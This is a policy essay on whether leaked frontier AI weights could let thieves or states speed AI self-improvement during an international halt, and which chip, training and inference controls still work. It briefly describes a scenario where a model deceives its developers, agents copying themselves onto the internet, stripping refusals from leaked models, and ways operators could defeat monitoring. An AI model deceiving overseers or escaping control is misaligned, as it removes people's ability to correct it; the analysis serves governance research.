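A holder with 20,000 H100s could run as many agents as Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, enough to rent more than two million H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. Running the agents would take about 1% of that computing power, and the rest serves customers, trains models and runs experiments. A large holder could therefore match Anthropic's agents but have only a small fraction of its computing power for everything else.

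Agents also work around the clock, so 24 of them work as many hours as a hundred full-time employees, but the hours are not equally productive. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Many copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this in its model of AI research, where doubling the research effort less than doubles progress because parallel efforts duplicate each other.

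### How strong the loop is at the leading companies

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop has so far been too weak to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Multiplying the three numbers then gives 0.56, so each improvement would lead to another a little over half as large, until the gains faded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also expect the gain per point to keep rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

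By Anthropic's own ratings, AI is quickly taking over its research tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company rates its work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The ratings are fairly subjective because the company based them on internal documents and Slack messages.

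If Claude did its 26% of tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work. The evidence on how well AI makes the most important decisions is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

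Anthropic's earlier finding that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way now looks out of date. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

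METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the loop, but others can check little of it. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, a doubling like that would clear the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. But the productivity figures come from informal Slack polls, and they overstate the gain in research effort because research also needs chips.

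METR's finding does not show that the loop could sustain itself for a holder with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's pace doubled while its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Across the industry, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. A holder who cannot add chips would have only the algorithmic gains, and would need to improve algorithms about 2.4 times as fast as developers used to in order to match the old frontier pace. If all of Anthropic's acceleration came from better algorithms, its rate of algorithmic progress has roughly tripled. A holder who reproduced that rate on fixed chips would gain about 20 ECI points a year, compared with the frontier's earlier 15, which would be a serious problem for a long halt but not a fast takeoff. The holder would also need to run most of Anthropic's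 experiments, which use far more chips than any thief is likely to have.

The weights also leave out much of what Anthropic has learned. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by saying the details could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, a thief would need the company's research notes and code as well as its model. An attacker able to steal the weights might also be able to steal those in a separate theft. McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A holder of the weights therefore still needs skilled researchers for now.

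### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop it

The main disagreement is about how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is near zero, extra labour is of little use without more compute, just as an extra driver is of little use without another car. At high values, one can largely replace the other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their baseline model suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was about zero.

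There are good reasons to believe the second estimate. Some methods help only at large scale, so agents that can train only small models may miss them or pick the wrong methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pre-training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A holder stuck at the small-scale rate with no new chips would improve at about a sixth of the frontier's old pace. Data could also limit the holder. Developers now spend heavily on building reinforcement learning tasks, though AI may be able to do much of that work.

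On the other side, Whitfill and Wu point out that progress would depend less on compute if researchers could learn enough from smaller experiments. Capable agents might also waste fewer experiments by choosing them better. Developers' stock of chips has kept growing, so they have had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed stock, but a holder under a halt would look for them. METR also reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic. However, thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the absence of a bottleneck at a company with so much compute is weak evidence about a holder with a twentieth of it.

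In April Anthropic estimated that the gain in staff productivity from AI would have to be about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, to double the company's overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that fivefold faster labour would be enough. If each relationship held over a wide range, a tenfold increase in research labour would make progress 2.7 times as fast on Redwood Research's figure and 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's. METR later found that progress nearly doubled while staff reported a 12-fold gain, which favours a number closer to Redwood Research's. Neither figure is for a developer whose compute has stopped growing. Extra labour would probably help such a developer less.

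The loop might also speed up only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, at first, in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across all economically useful tasks. They expect some accelerations to end quickly, when the parts of the process that AI can't improve hold back the rest. Even a narrow acceleration could be dangerous. It is fairly easy to check whether a model has found a flaw in software, so a holder might greatly improve a model's hacking without getting anywhere near superintelligence.

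### Three holders compared

A group with sixteen H100s would need nearly all of them to hold a trillion-weight model in memory, so its agents would have to stop working whenever it ran an experiment. If the group used half of its computing for experiments, a year of them would total less than a twentieth of the operations in Kimi K2.5's final training run. The loop of agents improving AI would then be too slow to produce a fast takeoff.

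A shortage of people is less of an obstacle for a holder of leaked weights than a shortage of chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI lets companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000. If each chip ran 1.5 agents and each agent worked four times a person's hours, such a company would need about 16,000 H100s, which would cost around $500 million at 2025 prices.

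*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) takes the danger from small holders more seriously. It warns that leaked systems can keep improving, and that agents which had copied themselves onto the internet might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. Its threshold for concern is the level of ability at which AI could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and only a handful of people. But it counts anything below 100 times the compute of a frontier training run as "little". For Grok 4 that would be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take about 1.6 million H100s a year. A model could therefore reach the threshold while no small group had enough chips to make use of it. The paper calls its accounts of how rapid improvement might happen speculative, and says that such improvement may never happen.

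An open-weight developer is better placed, because it has experienced researchers as well as chips. If it had 10,000 H100s, it would need all of them and 10,000 more to run Anthropic's 30,000 agents. It would do better to run a few thousand agents and use most of its chips for post-training the stolen model. Matching Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 would take six weeks, or a little over a year if it also ran experiments in the same proportion to training as OpenAI did in 2024. It might still finish in six weeks if the agents could work out the right changes from small tests. Training alone would take more than a year and a half for a new model on the scale of Grok 4, and the result would probably be worse than the stolen model. A fast takeoff looks unlikely for such a developer unless better algorithms turn out to matter far more than chips.

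Only a state has enough of both to make a fast takeoff plausible. It is uncertain how many chips a state could put to work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has about a million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 70,000. A government could combine several sites, including those owned by the country's companies.

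Suppose a state had 100,000 H100s and used 20,000 of them to run 30,000 agents. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 on the rest would take about two and a half months. If the state divided compute between experiments and training in OpenAI's proportions, the whole round would take about two years. The third premise depends mainly on where between those times a round would fall. If agents could do nearly all their research without large experiments, the state might complete several rounds in a year, each starting with better researchers than the last. If they needed as many experiments as human researchers have, the state would improve its model more slowly than the leading developers did before the halt. Present evidence makes something in between most likely, so the state could probably build a clearly stronger model within a year or two. A takeoff within months would need better models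 to speed up research more than anyone has measured.

A stolen model that can already do AI research without people would make the first round much faster than one that needs supervision, and the state would need to recruit fewer experts. METR reported signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The same 100,000 chips could therefore be much more dangerous with a model stolen in 2028 than with one stolen today.

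### How a theft could make the leaders race

A theft could also speed up AI development by frightening the leaders into a race, even if the thief were nowhere near a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that has roughly tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China concentrates its chips at a well-defended site and remains only a couple of months behind. Later, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, OpenBrain continues because China is so close, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, and the United States keeps its lead because it has more chips.

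The story illustrates how a theft might affect decisions, and its pace depends on the assumptions built into it. thezvi thinks METR's findings put AI progress several months ahead of the story's schedule, but that is evidence about the pace, not about how a government would respond to a theft. The story also has no halt. OpenBrain keeps building better models, so the stolen one goes out of date much sooner than it would during a halt.

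Supporters of much stronger security give an example in which country X could reach superintelligence in about 8 months at full speed. Country Y steals X's best model but has a fifth as many chips. X's best guess is that Y would then need about 40 months, but it thinks Y could need anywhere from 5 to 80. Without the theft, Y would first have needed 12 to 24 months to build a similar model. The theft therefore cuts X's best guess for Y from 58 months to 40, which is still a long way off. But it cuts the shortest time Y might need from 17 months to 5, which is less than X would need itself.

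X could have spent most of 17 months on safety work and negotiation. With 5 months, it might not dare to slow down at all, even though Y is probably years away. A theft can therefore defeat a halt just by frightening the leaders, even if the third premise is false. X would also find it hard to trust Y's promise to stop, since neither side could easily check how the other was using its chips.

Some people think theft could calm a race instead. A country that can't see how strong its rival's models are may assume the worst and race harder, whereas two countries with the same model would each know what the other had, much as counting each other's missiles has helped nuclear powers limit theirs. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a stolen model also helps a country build better models, while a missile count doesn't add to its arsenal. The calming effect might win if the model adds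 little to AI research, but theft of a model that greatly speeds up research would probably make the race worse.

A leader that discovered a theft might threaten the thief's data centres instead of speeding up its own work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a situation in which countries hold back each other's AI projects with threats of sabotage. For this to work, security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals but weak enough for governments to see what their rivals were doing. Barnett and Scher doubt that this situation would be stable and rate its risk of war as high.

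Opinion on slowing down was already divided before any known theft. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary global slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. A confirmed theft would strengthen the opponents' case.

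## What can a halt still reach after the weights are out?

The authorities behind a halt can't take leaked weights back from a state or a small group, but both need chips to use them. A state with enough chips for a takeoff needs a very large site to house them, and very large sites are the easiest for the authorities to find. The fourth premise, that a halt cannot reach the holder, is therefore weaker for such a state than for a small group that only wants to run the leaked model.

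*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a hardware limit into three jobs: stopping prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. The first two should stay feasible even if the limit falls, because inspectors check each known chip separately and only a few factories make new ones. Finding undeclared chips gets much harder as clusters shrink, and small clusters matter more once weights have spread. The controls below run roughly from least to most burdensome for lawful users.

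### Capping new training runs

A cap on training compute affects ordinary users little at first, because they keep the models they have. After a leak, a low enough cap would still stop a company with a large declared cluster from doing what Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit. MIRI's draft has the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others ban only runs above 10²⁷. Those two would require a licence for a project the size of Composer 2.5 but not ban it. Only MIRI's draft bans post-training above a numerical threshold, and post-training is the kind of training most useful to someone who already has the weights.

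Under any of these caps a holder could still run the model, strip out its refusals and make small improvements.

A government could write a cap into law fairly quickly, but proving to a rival that nobody has broken it is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre registers all its chips' work, outsiders rerun a sample, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 of them, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.6% of its chip-hours. To rule out a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP, it would have to account for 99.96%. The reruns also need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

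### Gathering chips into registered data centres

Moving chips into registered sites lets the authorities inspect them, which would prevent companies and cloud providers from secretly developing leaked weights on declared clusters. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

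The basic version needs no new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas chips that report their own location would first need better protection against tampering. Lawful users could still rent computing power remotely, but businesses that keep their own chips on site, often to protect confidential data, would lose more.

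Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the remainder belongs to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips outside the register. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips or 62,500 clusters of sixteen.

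Authorities that know who bought the chips may still have to find the building that houses them. In one test, a classifier working from satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for what authorities can detect rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not rule out that an owner trying to hide a site could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

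Registration therefore works well for controlling holders who could greatly improve a stolen model, but poorly for a group with sixteen chips, which would be almost impossible to find, though it could do much less with the model.

### Limiting smaller clusters

Authorities could lower the size at which owners must register clusters, or cap the memory of unregistered clusters. MIRI's proposed memory cap would make secret training easier to detect, because a violator would need far more sites.

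MIRI expects other measures to make secrecy harder still. The initial roundup of chips would leave few to hide, researchers who reported secret work would get rewards and protection, and the United States and China could demand inspections of suspicious sites. MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This seems plausible for a network of tens of thousands of sites, but much less so for a holder who only wants to run the weights, which takes one site and a few people.

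Lowering the registration limit would reach more of those holders, but also many more innocent owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (about 100 H100s). A limit of eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, would cover far smaller sites, including those of university laboratories and small companies with no interest in frontier AI.

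Below that size the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, so even their cautious conclusions about detection are somewhat optimistic for models small enough to run on those cards.

### Telling training from inference

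If inspectors could tell whether monitored chips were training models or running them, AI services could continue while training stopped. The most promising method that Scher and Thiergart describe is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside.

Such a link is enough for inference because text takes up little data. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its service, 128 chips would send roughly half a megabyte of text per second. Training across several groups of chips needs far more. One round of corrections to a trillion weights is about a terabyte at one byte each, which would take three weeks to send at that speed. Newer training methods exchange less data, so the limit would have to tighten as they improved, or the halt would have to restrict research on them. Scher and Thiergart think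 that existing technology needs only minor changes to enforce such a limit, and that inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code.

Other methods are less mature. Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could reliably classify a chip's work from its power use if a state were trying to mislead them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that looks for the repeating pattern of training in readings from a power meter outside the chips, and estimates what it would cost an operator to defeat the detector. The readings come from a mathematical model, so nobody has yet shown that the detector works at a real data centre. A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

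This method is meant to allow inference, so it does not stop a holder from running a leaked model. Running agents that read papers, write code and plan experiments also counts as inference. A halt that relied on this method could prevent a holder from training a successor on monitored chips, but it could not prevent them from using the leaked model to work out how to train one.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of secret research elsewhere. This could catch a holder of the weights that needed the large monitored clusters to use its discoveries, but not one that did both the research and the training in secret. The paper adds that because inference takes relatively few chips, monitoring what chips do gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant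 clusters.

If the authorities monitored 99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, about 200,000 would remain unmonitored. Scattered among many owners, these would be little use for training a frontier model. But if they were all comparable to H100s, they would be enough for more than 12,000 clusters of sixteen, each able to run a model with a trillion weights.

### Allowing only approved models to run

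Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, authorities must either look for prohibited uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. MIRI's draft provides for neither. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained a dangerous model, partly because controls on inference are more invasive.

To look for prohibited uses, a person or program has to examine what people ask, but checking which model they are using could leave their questions private.

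*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check which model a company is running. For each request, the company records intermediate results of the calculation and cryptographic fingerprints of them. The customer then picks a block of the calculation, repeats it inside a protected area of a processor, and compares the results, which would not match if the company had substituted another model. A treaty inspector could play the customer's part, but would also need to know that the company had recorded all its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that problem by monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of what the chips had done, but someone would still have to judge whether the work was allowed.

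Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the broadest assessment of how ready such methods are. It rates twenty ways of governing inference.

| Readiness | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | 15 | Customer accounts, usage records, output filters, rate limits |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from protected hardware of which model is running |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output |
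| Speculative | 1 | Monitoring the power used by each request |

"Usable now" means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, but it may fall well short of what a treaty would need. The ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The methods that would best prove a model's identity are mostly in the later rows. Google and Nvidia sell protected computing hardware, but none of the four large providers Ansari examined builds it into its standard model service. Mathematical proofs still take far too much computation for frontier models.

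If the checks worked, they would stop a holder from running a leaked model on any monitored chip, and would also detect a fine-tuned version of an approved one. That would make them more durable than filters or trained refusals. They would heavily burden lawful users of open models, since anyone who adapted one would need approval for the new version. The authorities would also have to withdraw a leaked model from everyone using it safely. The checks would not affect the unmonitored clusters.

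### Checking who rents the chips

A holder without enough chips can rent them, so cloud providers could check customers' identities and report suspicious work. All four providers in Ansari's study already require accounts and keep records that link requests to customers, though these measures are less thorough than the checks banks make. Simple identity checks would be a small burden for most customers. Also requiring providers to record what each customer does would be intrusive. Ansari compares such recording to surveillance of communications and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow it.

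These measures work best against unsophisticated users. Thirteen of Ansari's twenty methods are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one, and three against a state. Anthropic's experience with some 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that a determined company can get past ordinary account checks too.

Ansari rates none of the twenty measures as adequate against a state that runs models on its own computers, and only three as partly effective. Most of the twenty depend on a provider that cooperates, and here the state is the provider. A private person running an open model at home has no provider. Ansari concludes that control in such cases depends on the hardware itself.

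### How the size of the model changes the burden

The cost of all these controls depends on how many chips a holder needs. The table shows the largest model that would fit in the chips' memory at half a byte per weight, with no room left for working memory. The last column combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues and of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips | Largest model | Under MIRI's draft | Finding an undeclared site |
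|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 1.3 trillion weights | No need to register | Very difficult |
| 16 H100s | 2.6 trillion | No need to register | Very difficult |
| 100 H100s | 16 trillion | Must register | Difficult |
| 1,000 H100s | 160 trillion | Must register | Uncertain |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,600 trillion | Must register | Likely, unless the owner hides it well |

The largest open models have about 2.8 trillion weights, which puts them near the line between the table's second and third rows. Barnett thinks that if a released model fits on an unmonitored cluster, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Judging by the table, a model would have to be tens or hundreds of times larger than today's open ones before its size alone protected a halt.

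A smaller model that is dangerous only when many copies run at once can still need thousands of chips. Running 30,000 research agents, as Anthropic does, would take about 20,000 H100s by the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5, and registration would probably reveal a site that big. The same might be true of a model that is dangerous only when it uses enormous amounts of computation on each problem, a possibility Barnett raises. In either case, the authorities could leave small clusters alone, rely on the cheaper controls, and still keep the halt largely intact.

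If a few copies could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, the authorities would have to control almost every server that could run them, and they have no realistic way to do that at present. A halt would still keep the leaked model from getting much better, but the authorities would need other defences against what it can already do, such as patching software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials.

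### Holders outside the agreement

All these controls depend on a government willing to enforce them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Leaked weights would remove much of that delay for any country with enough chips to develop them further.

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, as long as its members control the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing. Export controls would keep countries that stayed out from buying new chips, and identity checks would keep those countries from renting members' chips. MIRI also proposes incentives to join, including access to the members' computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Members would impose sanctions on countries that refused and ban imports of their AI services.

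The argument is strong for training, which takes large numbers of advanced chips, but weaker for inference. MIRI notes that a country without many such chips couldn't run the best existing models at a competitive price. But a government that wanted a model for hacking or weapons research would not need to compete on price, and could run a few copies on chips it already had.

As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks and then the seizure or disabling of hardware, against members and non-members alike. A member leaving the agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its registered clusters, and would still face these measures if it then raced for superintelligence.

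MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek forbidden technology. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has been able to live with one more nuclear state, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built without enough care would probably kill everyone. North Korea is therefore a failure by MIRI's own standard. The repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is a better precedent, since it delayed a programme that needed large, visible facilities. MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage can't remove the risk entirely.

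### Smuggled chips, military sites and escalation

Smuggling weakens export controls and makes hidden chips harder to count, because smuggled chips often leave no sales records. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or threats could deal with a few uncooperative countries, but not if they had a great deal of untracked hardware. Governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement took effect. It matters where smuggled chips end up, because a hundred thousand in one country could support a serious attempt to develop a stolen model, while the same number scattered among hundreds of buyers would mostly let more people run one.

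Military data centres are a harder problem, since governments may refuse to let rivals inside. Satellite images and records of power supply and chip purchases would give partial reassurance. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to inspect, however, because inspectors can count them. Inspectors at a military data centre would also need to know what the chips were doing, which might reveal the secrets the site was built to protect.

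Force is also limited once weights have spread. Destroying a data centre stops the work there, but the holder still has the weights and can load them onto other chips. An attack could therefore delay a state that was training a successor model, but might have to be repeated each time the state rebuilt.

Sabotage also requires a target that rivals can see. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Rivals would have little to see if a state were running only a few copies of a stolen model. If that state had nuclear weapons, they might also decide that an attack was too dangerous. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be willing to enforce the agreement. That may be true of sanctions, but it is much less certain for strikes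 on a country that could retaliate.

MIRI acknowledges that if a state rushed to build superintelligence and the other members doubted that they could stop it, those with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race, using the chips still in their registered data centres. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce it would be enough.

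## Does the window for a useful halt close when the weights spread?

A halt is useful while the authorities can notice a violation, agree on what it means and act before anyone outside the halt gets a dangerous model. The most defensible answer is that the window closes when a holder's breakout time, the time they need to get such a model, becomes shorter than the time it takes to catch and stop them. Once weights have spread, the authorities have less time to act, in some cases none. A leak is the most sudden way for the window to close, but Barnett thinks the trouble starts earlier, when a developer trains a dangerous model. Chips and efficient methods could also spread too widely to control, and falling costs could put strong models within everyone's reach without any leak.

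### When a developer trains a dangerous model

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

- It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
- It can substantially help someone develop a model that does.
- Someone could modify it to cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it to help develop such a model.

The definition is broad because a model that is harmless in itself but good at AI research could lead to a harmful one. Since nobody can prove that such a model has been deleted, Barnett concludes that never training it would be far easier than containing it.

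He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversing it would be | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in algorithms; new AI paradigms and heavier computation at inference; training a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing autonomous models |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
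| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; too little deterrence |

The top row includes the release of a dangerous model, which supports the claim that a halt fails once weights have spread. But the row also includes training the model, and Barnett treats release as one possible consequence of training.

A halt could still be useful after an irreversible event. Barnett writes that containing a dangerous model "may prove prohibitively difficult", which is weaker than impossible. Suppose a state trained such a model, kept it secure and then joined a halt. Its rivals could never be sure that it had no hidden copy, and that doubt might break the agreement, but nobody else would have gained any new ability, whereas after a leak somebody would have.

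It is also unclear which models meet the definition. Barnett would let people keep running existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. That view has become harder to defend for the best closed models since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If those models do meet the definition, the critical moment has passed by Barnett's account, but a halt could still prevent much more dangerous successors.

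Barnett concedes that his pathways have no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous development by itself, and nobody knows a model's capabilities before it is trained. Governments might recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he recommends acting early. This advice is sensible, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular leak has made a halt pointless.

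Other advocates of a halt think it could start much later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls its proposal Plan A. As the economist Li Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 with models at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Those models would easily meet Barnett's definition. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan relies on about 99% of AI computing power being in large data centres that governments can declare, so that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

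Even a small share of the world's chips could be dangerous at that level. In Plan A's scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide in early 2029. At the earlier estimate of 1.5 agents per chip, it could run about 750,000 copies of a stolen model, each as good as a top expert. A halt that starts so late therefore depends much more on keeping the weights secure than one that starts now.

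### When chips and methods have spread too far

Even if no frontier weights leaked, a halt could also fail if someone outside it had enough chips to train a dangerous model from scratch. Under MIRI's agreement, some chips would escape monitoring. A researcher on MIRI's team guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but says nobody knows the real number. One owner with the lower number could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 19 months, and one with the higher number could do it in 12 days, not counting experiments. A halt might survive the first case but probably not the second. In practice, many owners would hold these chips, and the total should fall each year as some wear out, if no new ones go missing.

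Methods are harder to contain than chips. The same researcher cites a study in which about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. Chip controls alone would therefore stop only about a third of such research, though a developer may still need a large cluster to confirm that a method works at scale. Restricting researchers could do more. The MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.

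A leaked model that was good at AI research would undermine this control. Inspectors can interview 500 people and place auditors in their companies, but they can't do the same with copies of a model on a hidden cluster. The MIRI researcher accepts that widespread AI systems that can do AI research on their own "would hurt many plans", and gives this as a main reason to start a halt soon.

A government can seize smuggled chips that it finds, but nobody can withdraw a published method, which is why Barnett puts progress in algorithms in his top row.

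### When strong models become cheap

Even if nobody leaked or smuggled anything, strong models might become available to everyone as costs fall. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will end up close to the leaders because extra compute has diminishing returns. They use a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

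L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is a floor that the loss can't go below with any amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

One analysis compares a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with someone who always spends $1,000. Both benefit as chips get 1.4 times and algorithms 2.8 times more efficient each year. The leader's advantage grows at first, peaks about three years after $1,000 was a leading budget, and then shrinks. With an older version of the formula, the peak comes after about ten years. People who only want to run a model catch up faster, because the price of inference at a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year.

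The evidence on whether the window closes is mixed. Models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have come very close to the best models overall. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead, their data were inconclusive, and the gap may have been constant or growing. They also warn that their argument may not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, and that small differences can be decisive in contests between opponents. These exceptions matter here because reinforcement learning now produces many of the largest gains and hacking is a contest between opponents.

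Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are far ahead a "governance window", because regulators can then concentrate on a few companies. For a halt, though, the size of the lead matters less than how capable cheap models become. A halt would freeze the frontier, and the table estimates how long a small developer would take to reach it. It assumes that the last model before the halt cost $500 million to train and that the small developer has $1 million. Both budgets are invented, but the growth rates come from Gundlach and colleagues, except that the slower-research case uses the MIRI researcher's guess.

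| What keeps improving during the halt | Fall in cost per year | Time to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods, at the old rates | 3.9-fold | 4.5 years |
| Chips at the old rate, methods at a third of it | 2-fold | 9 years |
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 18 years |
| Neither | None | Never |

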